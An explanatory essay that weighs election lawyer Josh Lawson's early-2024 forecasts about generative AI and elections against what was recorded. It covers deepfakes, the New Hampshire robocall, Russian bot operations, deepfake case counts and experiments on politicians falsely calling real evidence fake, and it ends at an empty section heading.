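# Josh Lawson on how much AI affected the 2024 elections

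## Who Josh Lawson is and what he expected in 2024

Josh Lawson is an election lawyer who has worked on risks to voting for a state government, two technology companies and a policy institute. During the 2024 US election year he led the AI Elections Initiative at Aspen Digital, a programme of the non-profit Aspen Institute. The initiative brought together election officials, technology companies, journalists and civil society groups to prepare for the misuse of generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video. Lawson made several public forecasts about how generative AI would affect that year's elections, nearly all of them in the first six weeks of 2024. His forecasts are a fair test of how well people in the field understood the threat, because he made them early and specified the kinds of electoral races, messages and victims he had in mind.

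### Career

Lawson was chief state elections counsel in North Carolina before he moved to Meta as head of electoral and emerging risk. According to his Aspen Institute biography, he has also worked as an editor at the White House and as an attorney in private practice. He was new to Aspen when 2024 began. Aspen Digital's *Launching the A.I. Elections Initiative* (2024) announced the organisation's project on 5 January. Three days later, the election-law scholar Rick Hasen wrote on his blog, in *Aspen Launches New Initiative on AI and Elections* (2024), that Lawson was leading it.

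Lawson moved from Aspen to OpenAI at some point between mid-June 2024 and 2025, so he may or may not have been at Aspen on election day. He moderated an online panel on 1 May 2024 as Aspen's director of AI and democracy (Aspen Institute, *Data, Democracy, and Decisions*, 2024), and the Associated Press still gave him that title on 17 June. Stanford Law School's *Josh Lawson*, a 2025 conference biography, describes him as leading product policy work at OpenAI, and Atlantic Council's *Josh Lawson*, a 2025–2026 fellowship profile, gives his title as head of civic and strategic risk. His Aspen colleagues Tom Latkowski and Vivian Schiller signed Aspen Digital's end-of-year review of the elections, but he did not, so the review may not reflect his views.

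### The "first AI election"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after that year's US midterms. The next national vote was the first in which any campaign, prankster or foreign government could cheaply use generative AI tools like it. In December 2023 the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), noted that 2024 would be the first presidential election in which software that could make convincing fakes in seconds was easy to get. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023), Nancy Gibbs, director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, had already said that 2024 would be remembered as the first AI election. Aspen Digital used the same phrase, in quotation marks, to launch its initiative.

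Most of the worry was about deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The Brennan Center for Justice's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* describes how commentators feared that deepfakes would flood social media until voters could no longer tell truth from fiction. Fake audio of a candidate had already circulated in Slovakia days before its 2023 election, and in January 2024 a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary.

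### Lawson's forecasts

Lawson stated his views most fully in *Preparing for the AI Election Impact*, an interview that Aspen published on 1 February 2024. John Peabody (2024) interviewed Lawson, Schiller and Latkowski together, and Lawson often answered as "we", so some of the views below were the team's as well as his. He gave no probabilities, but his wording ranged from "worried" to "high likelihood". That difference matters when events seem to prove him right or wrong.

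Lawson was "less concerned" that deepfakes of the top presidential candidates would go unchecked, because journalists and rival campaigns had strong reasons to expose them. He did not say that such fakes would be rare, or that everyone who saw one would also see it debunked. He also thought AI could still matter in the presidential race. Small changes in turnout in a few places often settle even the biggest contests, and false messages could go straight to voters there through channels such as text messages, which most detection efforts do not reach.

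He worried more about local races. Local newspapers have shrunk, so there might be no reporter to check a fake video of a candidate for a minor office, and the candidate might not manage to correct the record before the vote. A week after the interview he made the same point in an NPR story, Michigan Public's *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble* (2024), saying he feared a fake of somebody at the top of the ticket less than trouble in "your local mayor's race". In June he told the Associated Press that AI threats affect "close races and low-profile contests where slight shifts matter" and where fewer people are available to correct misleading stories.

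*‘Congress is pathetic’*, the June article by Swenson, Merica and Burke (2024), describes a case from 2022, when Adrian Perkins, the mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana, was running for re-election. A rival political action committee aired a television ad that put his face on the body of an actor playing a schoolboy in trouble with the principal. The ad was satire and carried a label, so it is weak evidence that voters mistake fakes for real footage. It fits Lawson's point about resources better, because Perkins had too little money and staff to respond. He counts the ad among many reasons for his defeat. However, firms selling AI to campaigns told the same reporters that most local use so far was minimal and involved chores such as analysing surveys and drafting social media posts.

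Lawson's most specific worry was that false messages about when, where or how to vote would be aimed at a small area or group to keep people from voting, which he called "hyperlocal voter suppression". The tactic is old, but he expected AI to make the messages more persuasive and tailor each one to its audience. He also told NPR that live conversations with a synthetic voice would become possible, "likely before the election itself". Deceiving voters about the time and place of voting was already illegal under federal law, and on 8 February the Federal Communications Commission ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal too. Lawson doubted that this would stop the worst offenders, who know that they are breaking the law. In an Associated Press story that Fortune (2024) published on the day of the ruling, he advised voters to prepare for personalised spam by phone, text and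 social media.

Lawson also expected AI translation to bring non-English speakers tailored propaganda in languages that had been out of reach for most bad actors. Costs would fall because an operation that once needed fluent writers for each community would now need only software. He did not say which languages or which foreign or domestic groups he had in mind, so the forecast is easy to confirm with a single case and hard to refute.

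He was most confident that propagandists would use AI to build fake news sites and to push out masses of material in a crisis, telling Peabody there was a "high likelihood" of both. He called the fake sites "astroturfing", though the word more often means faked grassroots support. The crises he had in mind were violent unrest and post-election disputes, when people want news faster than reporters can verify it. He added that reliable tools for spotting manipulated media were unlikely to arrive before the vote, and that communities would have to rely on trusted local voices and factual reporting instead.

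Lawson was also "quite concerned" that general distrust would increase the liar's dividend, the benefit a public figure gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. He was thinking of leading candidates, though he expected the press to handle deepfakes of them. Even a newsroom that can show a video is fake might not persuade a suspicious public that another one is real.

Despite these concerns, Lawson hoped voters would come to treat deepfakes like spam, as "around, annoying, but not alarming". He expected this to take time, and asked on NPR whether the country would get there by November. He thought laws alone would not be enough, and that campaigns, platforms and voters also had to develop norms for using AI. His hope is in some tension with his fear of the liar's dividend, because voters who shrug off everything suspicious may also shrug off genuine recordings. Lawson recognised this risk,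 and warned in the interview against letting healthy scepticism grow into a broad distrust of facts.

Some of these ideas came from others. Aspen's launch notice, published four weeks before the interview, drew on conversations with more than 60 experts and already included the liar's dividend, closed messaging services and messages aimed at particular languages and places. It also warned of automated harassment of election officials and AI-written malware, neither of which Lawson raised with Peabody. His forecasts are best read as an experienced practitioner's selection from what specialists were already saying.

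### The briefing for the secretaries of state

Aspen took the same concerns to election officials. On 8 February 2024 the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members are the chief election officials in most states, held a workshop on AI at its winter conference in Washington. Aspen's slides divided the problem into supply, demand and distribution, and used a false message about one polling place as an example.

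The risks in the launch notice fit under those headings. On the supply side, AI makes convincing content cheap and quick to produce, in as many versions as the sender wants. Distribution is how that content reaches voters, and the notice's concerns here include closed messaging services that outsiders cannot monitor, as well as platforms that had cut their safety staff. Demand is how ready people are to believe a false message or disbelieve a true one. Aspen Digital thought people with low digital literacy and members of language minorities were likely targets.

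A false message about a single polling place, a version of which Lawson described to NPR, shows why the three belong together. Someone uses a human-sounding AI voice to call a voter with false information about that voter's polling place, then repeats the call to others in several languages. Supply hardly limits this, since the software can hold each conversation separately. Each call reaches one person and leaves no public post for a fact-checker to find. The voter really needs the information, rather than wanting to believe something bad about a politician. An election office can therefore address demand without catching the caller, by giving voters a well-known place to check, and Lawson urged officials to keep investing in this. In one of the checklists Aspen later published on the problem, Aspen Digital (2024) warned that AI could add personal details and interactive exchanges to such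 messages.

Lawson probably did not present the slides. NASS's *Event Agenda* lists the workshop's speakers as Schiller, who headed Aspen Digital, and Adriana Stephan, an election security analyst at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agenda was open to change, and two weeks later Latkowski (2024), in *Inaugural A.I. Elections Newsletter*, wrote only that "we presented" to around 250 people. The slides therefore count as Aspen's work. Lawson's own words from that day are the ones in the NPR and Associated Press stories, and they agree with the slides on the danger of targeted messages to individual voters.

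### How he differed from the louder predictions

Others predicted something bigger and more visible. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and professor emeritus at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press in December 2023 that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation" and was "completely terrified", though he admitted he could not prove it. He imagined fake footage of Biden being rushed to hospital, of bank runs and of bombings. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, a remark that Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* later quoted. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects similar predictions, including a 2023 warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

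One of the quotes they collected came from a conference that Aspen Digital and Columbia University held in March 2024. Hillary Clinton said there that "anybody who's not worried is not paying attention", according to a machine-made transcript, *AspenAIElections_March2024* (2024). Schiller told the same audience that nothing terrified her more than a world in which people stop believing anything they see or hear. Lawson was also worried. He called the year "an all-hands-on-deck moment for American democracy", and his scenario of content flooding in during a crisis is similar to Etzioni's scenario of fake bombings.

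Etzioni and Jourová worried about fakes of famous people, which millions might see. Lawson thought the press could deal with many of those, and he focused instead on small races, private messages and minority languages, where a fake might mislead voters before anyone who could correct it noticed. The Associated Press had reported similar fears in December about text messages and false voting notices on WhatsApp, and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told Swenson and colleagues that AI misinformation was easier to spot in prominent races.

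This difference also means that the standard objection to the alarm applies only partly to Lawson. Simon and Altay argue that people overrated AI because mass persuasion is hard with any tools. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on the choice of candidate in US general elections. That is a serious problem for anyone who expected a deepfake to change millions of minds, but less of one for Lawson's polling-place call, which only has to send a willing voter to the wrong building. Simon and Altay also stress how hard it is to reach a target audience, and this does count against him, because a false message has to reach the right voters and they have to believe it. An operation big enough to swing a statewide result would probably reach someone who reports it, though a smaller one could swing a mayoral race decided by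 a few dozen votes.

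## The predicted fakes compared with what was recorded

Lawson does not appear to have published an assessment of the 2024 elections after the vote. His last known interview on the subject was in August 2024, on Tim Boyum's programme *Front Porch Politics*. According to Spectrum News 13's *Combatting misinformation in elections* (2024), he noted that many other countries were voting that year and warned that people were using social media to sow discord in American communities.

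Lawson's colleagues Latkowski and Schiller wrote the published retrospective. In *The First AI Elections*, they concluded that the worst cases had not happened, "at least, not at scale", but they thought it was not entirely true that AI was "the dog that didn't bark", as some people were calling it. The full version, Aspen Digital's *First AI Elections*, describes the impact of misleading AI content as "uneven and far more subtle than anticipated".

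Most other reviewers agreed. The Brennan Center for Justice wrote in February 2025 that it would be a stretch to claim AI had transformed US elections. Zeve Sanderson, who studies online politics at New York University, said in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024) that it "wasn't quite the year of AI elections". Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024) reported little clear evidence of an impact, but added that some experts thought the full story was not yet known.

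### Deepfakes of politicians

Lawson expected journalists and rival campaigns to catch fakes of the presidential candidates. Others feared there would be no time to catch a late one. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, told NPR that the "nightmare situation" was a bombshell video or recording appearing in the day or so around the election. The FBI warned voters about two deepfake videos on the Saturday before the US vote, as Fortune (2024) reported, but neither caused the chaos Farid feared.

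In August Donald Trump posted some of the campaign's best-known fakes, images falsely showing Taylor Swift and her fans endorsing him. According to R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III*, online users questioned the pictures, the press corrected the record, and days later Swift endorsed Kamala Harris, saying that the fakes had contributed to her decision to speak publicly. Lawson expected fakes in big races to play out roughly this way. However, Swift has a far larger audience than almost any politician, so her case is a poor guide to how well other victims can respond.

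Figures from Meta also point to a small problem. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners identified during major 2024 elections, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024). That figure leaves out anything the fact-checkers never saw, and Meta had an interest in a low number. The company also said it had refused 590,000 requests to make images of Biden and the main presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the US election. Plenty of people wanted such images, though many may have wanted them only as a joke.

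The strongest claim that a deepfake changed a result concerns Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023. Days before the vote, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging it. His party came second. Aspen Digital says the recording cost him the election, but cites no poll or analysis of the vote as evidence. *The apocalypse that wasn't*, from Harvard's Ash Center, gives the recording as its first example of a kind of fake that appeared many times in 2024, with no clear sign that any of it had a real effect.

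The size of the defeat also makes Aspen's claim hard to accept without evidence. Progressive Slovakia finished about five percentage points behind the winner, Robert Fico's Smer party. The recording could have decided which of them came first only if, within a few days, it moved about one voter in 40 from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or led about one in 20 to abandon Progressive Slovakia without switching to Smer. That is possible, but Šimečka's defeat is not evidence that it happened, since voters had many other reasons to choose Fico.

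During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election was cancelled, and it urged her supporters not to vote. She won. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, quotes the head of Britain's Electoral Commission as saying that a similar fake there would "move a significant amount of votes". Connolly's victory does not refute him, because she may have lost some votes and won anyway. Nor does a candidate's defeat after a fake prove that the fake worked.

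In Bangladesh, a conservative, majority-Muslim country, someone circulated an AI-made picture of Rumeen Farhana, an opposition politician, in a bikini, and she faced sexual harassment online. Her party boycotted the January 2024 election, so the picture can hardly have lost her a seat. Vote counts don't measure this harm, which is to the woman herself and perhaps to other women thinking of entering politics. Lawson's forecasts did not cover it either. He wrote and spoke about fakes that might deceive voters, but a sexual deepfake can humiliate its subject even if everyone knows it is false.

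Lawson worried most about deepfakes in local races, where the recorded cases are few and mostly mild. In his home state of North Carolina, a Democratic donor paid for a website that used an AI copy of the voice of Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor, to read absurd quotations. The donor told reporters that the site made clear it was a joke, according to WRAL's *‘Are we ready?’* (2024), but Robinson's Democratic opponent condemned it. Researchers at New York University found a political action committee that had used a deepfake in an attack ad on X, and a candidate for governor who had created deceptively altered images. They also found county and state campaigns that openly disclosed their use of digital tools. None of these cases matches the one Lawson described, in which a fake of a minor candidate goes unchecked and fools voters.

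### False voting instructions

The Biden robocall is the clearest case of AI used to keep people from voting. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a call in what sounded like the president's voice. It told Democrats to save their votes for the November election, as though they could not vote in both. The caller ID falsely showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

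Steve Kramer, a Democratic consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, commissioned the call. He paid Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, $150 to make the recording with commercial voice-cloning software, and Carpenter said it took less than 20 minutes. Kramer said he did it to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and a telecoms company that carried the calls agreed to pay another $1 million. New Hampshire prosecutors also brought criminal charges against Kramer, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

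The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. Biden was not on the ballot, but his supporters wrote in his name and he beat Phillips by about 55,000 votes. If 25,000 calls each kept a different Biden supporter at home, Biden would have won by about 80,000 votes without the calls. If they all kept Phillips supporters at home instead, Biden would still have won by about 30,000 without them. So the robocall cannot have changed the winner. It probably kept only a small fraction of 25,000 people from voting, since many people do not answer unknown numbers, and those who did had to believe that the president was calling to tell them not to vote.

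The same numbers are more worrying in a mayoral race, where a few thousand calls could exceed the margin of victory and almost any candidate could afford $150. The robocall supports this part of Lawson's argument better than the rest.

Kramer's call supports the rest of Lawson's forecast less well. Lawson predicted messages tailored to each audience and live conversations with a synthetic voice. The call was one fixed recording, which a human impersonator could have made. It also came before Lawson's February interview, so it was part of the reason for his concern and cannot count as a prediction that came true. The same is true of the Slovak and Bangladeshi fakes, which Latkowski and Schiller present as reasons people were worried at the start of the year. They thought all three incidents "remained isolated rather than widespread".

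There is little sign that a wave of similar calls followed. The North Carolina elections board told WRAL that it had received no reports of such incidents before the state's March primary. Later that year, before the general election, R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* observed that fakes about voting procedures had been less common than fakes about candidates. The Brennan Center for Justice does include activists' use of AI "to support voter suppression efforts" in its account of 2024, though that phrase could cover much more than false messages to voters.

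### Foreign-language and foreign-run operations

Lawson expected propagandists to use AI to produce material in languages that few of them could write. Aspen Digital's review includes no example of this. Its main foreign example is Meliorator, software that a Russian-backed operation used to create fake social media users. The operators could create large numbers of them, many supposedly American, and have them post false stories and repeat one another's claims. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 X accounts that it linked to the operation, and Canadian and Dutch authorities joined the FBI in issuing a public warning.

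Latkowski and Schiller wrote that the operation had a "significant effect" and that some of its accounts had more than 100,000 followers. The warnings are good evidence that the operation existed and used AI, but the evidence that it had an effect is much weaker. A follower may be another fake account or someone who scrolls past every post, and the review gives no estimate of how many Americans read the posts or changed their minds. Meliorator also fits Lawson's forecast poorly, because an account that poses as an ordinary American threatens English speakers at least as much as it threatens the language minorities he was worried about.

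People used AI to translate political material in 2024, but the recorded examples are mostly harmless. The Brennan Center for Justice lists translation among the ways candidates and their supporters used AI, alongside making memes and contacting voters. Lawson's forecast was therefore right about the technology, since translation did become cheap enough for ordinary campaigns. It is much harder to say whether propagandists used it to reach isolated communities, because English-speaking journalists and researchers are unlikely to come across a false message in Hmong or Haitian Creole.

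His prediction of decoy news sites, one of the two he had called highly likely, was more accurate. Foreign adversaries set up copycat news sites and filled them with fake stories that appeared to be AI-generated, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. The other prediction he had called highly likely was that propagandists would flood the public with AI content during a crisis such as a post-election dispute, but it was never properly tested in the United States. Fortune reported on election day that Telegram channels with more than 500,000 right-wing users were spreading claims that they would dispute any result except a Trump victory, but Trump won and Harris conceded the next day.

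Some foreign fakes attributed to AI did not need it. In late October 2024, a video appeared to show an election worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, destroying ballots. US agencies blamed Russian actors. The R Street Institute calls the video a deepfake, but anyone could have filmed it with someone to play the worker and some printed paper.

### The study of 78 cases

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tried to work out how often AI made this kind of difference. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, covers every case in WIRED magazine's database of known AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They classed each case by whether someone had meant to deceive. A fake video of a candidate saying something he never said counted as deceptive, while parody, open use by a campaign and chatbot errors did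 not.

Half of the cases, 39 of 78, involved no deceptive intent. Campaigning was the most common use in this group. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read his typed messages to voters, and told them it was cloned. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to protect themselves from government retribution. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Without them, 35 of 74 cases were deceptive.

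Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. They also cite fact-checkers' counts of "cheap fakes", misleading edits made with ordinary tools. These were seven times as common as AI content in the News Literacy Project's record of misinformation about the US election, and more than 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* similarly reports that many of the viral items its staff checked were cheap fakes.

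Latkowski and Schiller repeat the study's main findings, but they overstate the first by shortening it to "Half of AI deepfakes are not deceptive". The study covered 78 reported uses of AI, some of which were not deepfakes, and nobody knows what share of all political deepfakes are deceptive. Uses that are not deceptive can still be harmful, since a chatbot that gives a voter wrong information about an election can do as much damage as a person who lies about it.

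The cost estimates are persuasive for the kind of fake that made the news. A single recording or picture was already cheap to make without AI, so AI saved its maker little, and getting people to see it was the harder problem. The estimates are less persuasive against Lawson's scenario of tailored messages and live conversations. Hiring one voice actor for an afternoon might cost a few hundred dollars, but hiring enough people to make 10,000 phone calls would cost far more. The study could not test that scenario because the database held little or nothing like it.

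### What the counts leave out

The database may have been so small because deceptive AI content was rare, or because people used it where no one was counting. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge both possibilities but lean towards the first. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, think there is too little data to choose between them. They accept that the worst predictions failed, but think it is just as hasty to declare that political misinformation "is not an AI problem", as the second half of Kapoor and Narayanan's title does.

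Their view comes from their team's attempt at New York University to build a better list of AI use in US campaigns, especially below the national level. Brennen and colleagues asked political consultants for material through the consultants' trade association but received very little. They suspect that consultants kept quiet because voters dislike AI. The researchers then searched Meta's and Google's public archives of political ads. Both companies label some AI content, but the label is only a small line of grey text on the ad and does not appear in the data that researchers can download, so research assistants had to look through the ads by hand. They ended up with 71 examples, many of which the national press had already covered.

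Other teams also found few examples. Researchers at Purdue University included posts by ordinary users and went back to 2017, and found just under 500. Brennen and colleagues imply that the German Marshall Fund's list had fewer than 100, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan put it at 133. The difference may come from the dates covered or the rules for counting. These numbers are very small for a year in which billions of people could vote, and they reflect what researchers could find more than what existed.

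The gaps in the data are largest where Lawson expected the most harm. Researchers' archives miss text messages and phone calls, as detection systems do. The databases would also omit any fake that fooled everyone. Most of them depend heavily on press reports, so they are unlikely to include deepfakes from a town without a reporter.

This does not mean that hidden fakes were common. Large operations leave traces even in private channels. The New Hampshire call went only to private phones, yet it became national news within a day or so. The record is therefore fairly good evidence against a secret campaign that reached hundreds of thousands of Americans, but weak evidence against a few hundred text messages in one county or a translated rumour in one community's group chats.

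Brennen and colleagues propose that platforms add a yes-or-no field for AI use to the ad data they already publish. Researchers could then count labelled ads in minutes. They would still have no way to count phone calls, text messages or ads whose makers had lied about using AI.

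## Claims that real evidence is fake, and the loss of trust

Databases of deepfakes also leave out the opposite deception, when someone dismisses a real recording as fake. After the 2024 vote, Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor who studies AI and elections, said in Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI and democracy* that politicians had disowned real material more often than fakes had deceived voters. He gave no figures. Lawson had warned of such false denials in February 2024. This is the hardest of his forecasts to check, because the harm is that voters stop believing real evidence.

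### How the liar's dividend works

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in a 2019 article on deepfakes. It refers to the advantage liars gain when the public knows that convincing fakes are easy to make. A politician embarrassed by a real recording can claim that it is fake. Most voters have no way to examine the recording themselves, and many distrust the journalists and experts who could do it for them, so the dispute is not settled. Some voters give the politician the benefit of the doubt, and others stop paying attention. In both cases the misconduct does the politician less damage, and other politicians have less reason to fear exposure.

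Politicians were dismissing real evidence as fake before generative AI. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives the example of Jim Fouts, an American mayor who in 2017 called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real. It also describes a more dangerous case in Gabon, where a video showed the president looking healthy, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup.

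In his Aspen Digital interview, Lawson feared that leading candidates would use this tactic on a public "too confused to decide what is real". He thought voters might then feel they had to rely on gut instinct instead of credible reporting, which would weaken accountability. He does not appear to have returned to the subject after the vote. His comments for OpenAI on the 2026 midterms, collected in WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026), covered reliable voting information and misuse of the company's tools, but not trust.

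### Trump and the Harris crowd

The best-known example from 2024 came in August, when Donald Trump wrote that Kamala Harris had "A.I.'d" a picture of a large crowd at her plane and that nobody had been there. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) explains why this was false. Thousands of people saw the crowd, and journalists took their own photographs of it. A viral post claimed the picture must be fake because the side of the plane showed no reflection of the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it.

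Jackson and Conroy point out that Trump was denying evidence of his opponent's popularity and had no scandal of his own to escape, so this was not quite the liar's dividend most people had imagined. Hany Farid suggests a more serious motive in The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*. If Trump had lost, the claim that Harris's crowds were fake would have helped him allege fraud. He won, so he didn't need it for that.

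Neither Farid nor Jackson and Conroy measured how many people believed Trump, and his victory three months later is not evidence that people believed him. Half of Lawson's forecast came true, since a top candidate did call a real event fake. There is no comparable evidence for the other half, that voters would be too confused to decide. A crowd at an airport is unusually easy to verify, but a secret recording of a private conversation is much harder because there may be no other witness. Jackson and Conroy mention one such case, in which Roger Stone, a political operative allied with Trump, blamed AI for a potentially incriminating recording.

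### Experiments on false denials

Schiff and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether the tactic works. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they ran five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement falsely dismissing the story. The researchers wrote these statements themselves and told participants so at the end.

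The researchers tested two strategies. One statement exploited uncertainty about what to believe, and the other blamed the politician's opponents to rally supporters. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers into one score.

Two of the studies compared written reports with video. The table shows how many standard deviations each false denial added to the score, compared with saying nothing. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers varied. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

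| Strategy | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Rallying supporters | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

Both strategies worked against a written story. In February 2021, 44% of those who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false denial. Across all four studies, the average gain against a written story was 0.17 for creating uncertainty and 0.21 for rallying supporters.

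The denials mostly failed against video. The exception was the November 2022 test of rallying supporters, which took place just after the midterms, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong. The wording of the denials may also explain part of the gap between text and video. A politician answering a video had to claim that someone had made a deepfake, while one answering a written story only had to say it was untrue.

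These results do not fit well with the fear that AI has made lying more rewarding. Politicians could always deny a written story, and AI changes little about that. AI should make it easier to deny a recording, but denials of recordings mostly failed. A further experiment, in October 2021, compared the uncertainty strategy with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Creating uncertainty beat the apology by 0.10, but its lead over the plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues accept that liars may gain no more today than in the past. They add that plain denials may work better now that people expect misinformation, a possibility their study could not test.

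However, the experiments are old for this subject. They ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In February 2021, 22% of participants had not heard of deepfakes, compared with only 8% of a different sample in November 2022. People who have since watched good AI video might find a false denial easier to believe. The researchers also did not test audio alone, the kind of evidence that Fouts dismissed.

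One of the experiments partly supports Lawson's idea of a confused public. In November 2022 the researchers asked participants whether the politician had made the remark reported in a written story. Without a response from the politician, 44% agreed that he or she had, compared with 35% or 36% after a false denial. The share who neither agreed nor disagreed rose from 31% to 36% with the uncertainty strategy and to 38% with the rallying strategy. Earlier studies used a vaguer question and found no significant change in belief, though the politicians still gained support. Some voters may therefore reward a denial without deciding that the story is false.

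Lawson feared that confused voters would fall back on gut instinct. If they do, a denial should work mainly on the politician's own party. The rallying strategy produced a gain of 0.28 among that party's supporters and 0.17 among the other party's, so politicians can apparently also win over people who don't already want to believe them.

The gains may be smaller in a real campaign, where a denial can come days after the story and journalists can answer it. In one test, a fact-check after the denial removed the politician's gain. But that gain was only 0.08, so the result is weak evidence that fact-checks solve the problem.

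### What AI adds to older distrust

When Schiller said in the Aspen Digital interview that trust in civic institutions, politics and traditional media was at a record low, Lawson agreed and added that this was true before generative AI. The experiments support this, since no more than a third of the participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media. Farid notes that after the 2020 election more than half of Republican voters believed Trump had rightfully won, a belief that politicians, celebrities and social media had spread without generative AI.

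Confidence in elections also depends heavily on who wins. According to R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Series Part IV*, confidence recovered nationally in 2024, largely because Trump's victory renewed his supporters' faith in the process. If AI had been the main influence on confidence, the first presidential election with cheap generative AI should have lowered it. The renewed faith of Trump's supporters could still have hidden a smaller effect from AI. Voters can also trust the count while doubting every video of a candidate, so we can infer little about their trust in videos from the recovery in election confidence.

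Experts who worry about AI and trust mostly have this second kind in mind. For the Atlantic Council, Jackson and Conroy interviewed nine people from technology, politics and related fields, surveyed a larger group and held a forum in January 2024. The experts' most widely shared worry was declining public confidence in news, media and institutions. One feared that working out the truth would become so laborious that large parts of the public would give up. Jackson and Conroy concluded that the risks of AI to elections were more like a cancer than a heart attack. Their research shows what informed people expected but did not measure whether voters were losing trust.

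The experiments by Schiff and colleagues measured trust in the media, and a single false denial did not lower it compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but this may be because an apology confirms that the press was right. Participants saw one or two scandals in one sitting, while the harm experts describe would build up over years of hearing such denials.

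Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who study technology and democracy at Harvard, argued that the dreaded "death of truth" had not happened in 2024 (*Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*, Schneier on Security, 2024). They were probably right about that year, but here too, one election is too short a period to rule out a gradual decline.

### Whether the warnings do harm

Persily thinks that alarm about AI itself contributes to the loss of trust. "AI panic is itself a democracy problem," he said at a Harvard and MIT event, according to the Ash Center's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024). He thought deepfakes were rare, but that media coverage could make them seem much more common and so lead people to lose trust in authentic content. He also thought democracy's problems had more to do with social causes than with AI. *Don't Panic Yet* similarly argues that alarm about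 AI and elections could reduce trust in democracy and satisfaction with it.

This is a serious objection, because the liar's dividend only works on people who know that fakes exist. Anyone who warns the public about deepfakes also makes it easier to dismiss real recordings. That includes Lawson, who said people "need to know these tools exist". The objection also has experimental support. In a 2022 paper that Schiff and colleagues cite, the political scientists John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to think genuine videos were fake.

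Lawson had seen the danger and warned against a broad distrust of facts, though he was not replying to Persily. In the same interview he urged people to promote credible sources and encourage one another to verify claims about candidates and voting. He also asked journalists to cover AI responsibly and not give publicity to people who misuse it.

His advice is better than telling people to doubt everything. At the Harvard and MIT event, the political theorist Danielle Allen recommended that people presume media is fictitious, although she also wanted them to identify trusted sources early. Suppose a voter sees 100 political videos, one of which is fake, and rejects half at random. The voter would reject about 50 real videos and have only an even chance of catching the fake. Persily also argued more generally after the election that most of the information people encounter is true, so deep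 scepticism makes decisions harder and drives people towards sources that only their own side trusts.

Lawson's approach works best for questions with an official answer. A voter who doubts a message about a polling place can call the election office, but no office can certify whether a candidate made a remark in private. For that, the voter has to rely on the press, which many people distrust and which can also be fooled. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026) describes that operation in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* and adds that most chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-made media, so asking a chatbot is a poor substitute for relying on the press.

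### Doubt in the 2026 campaign

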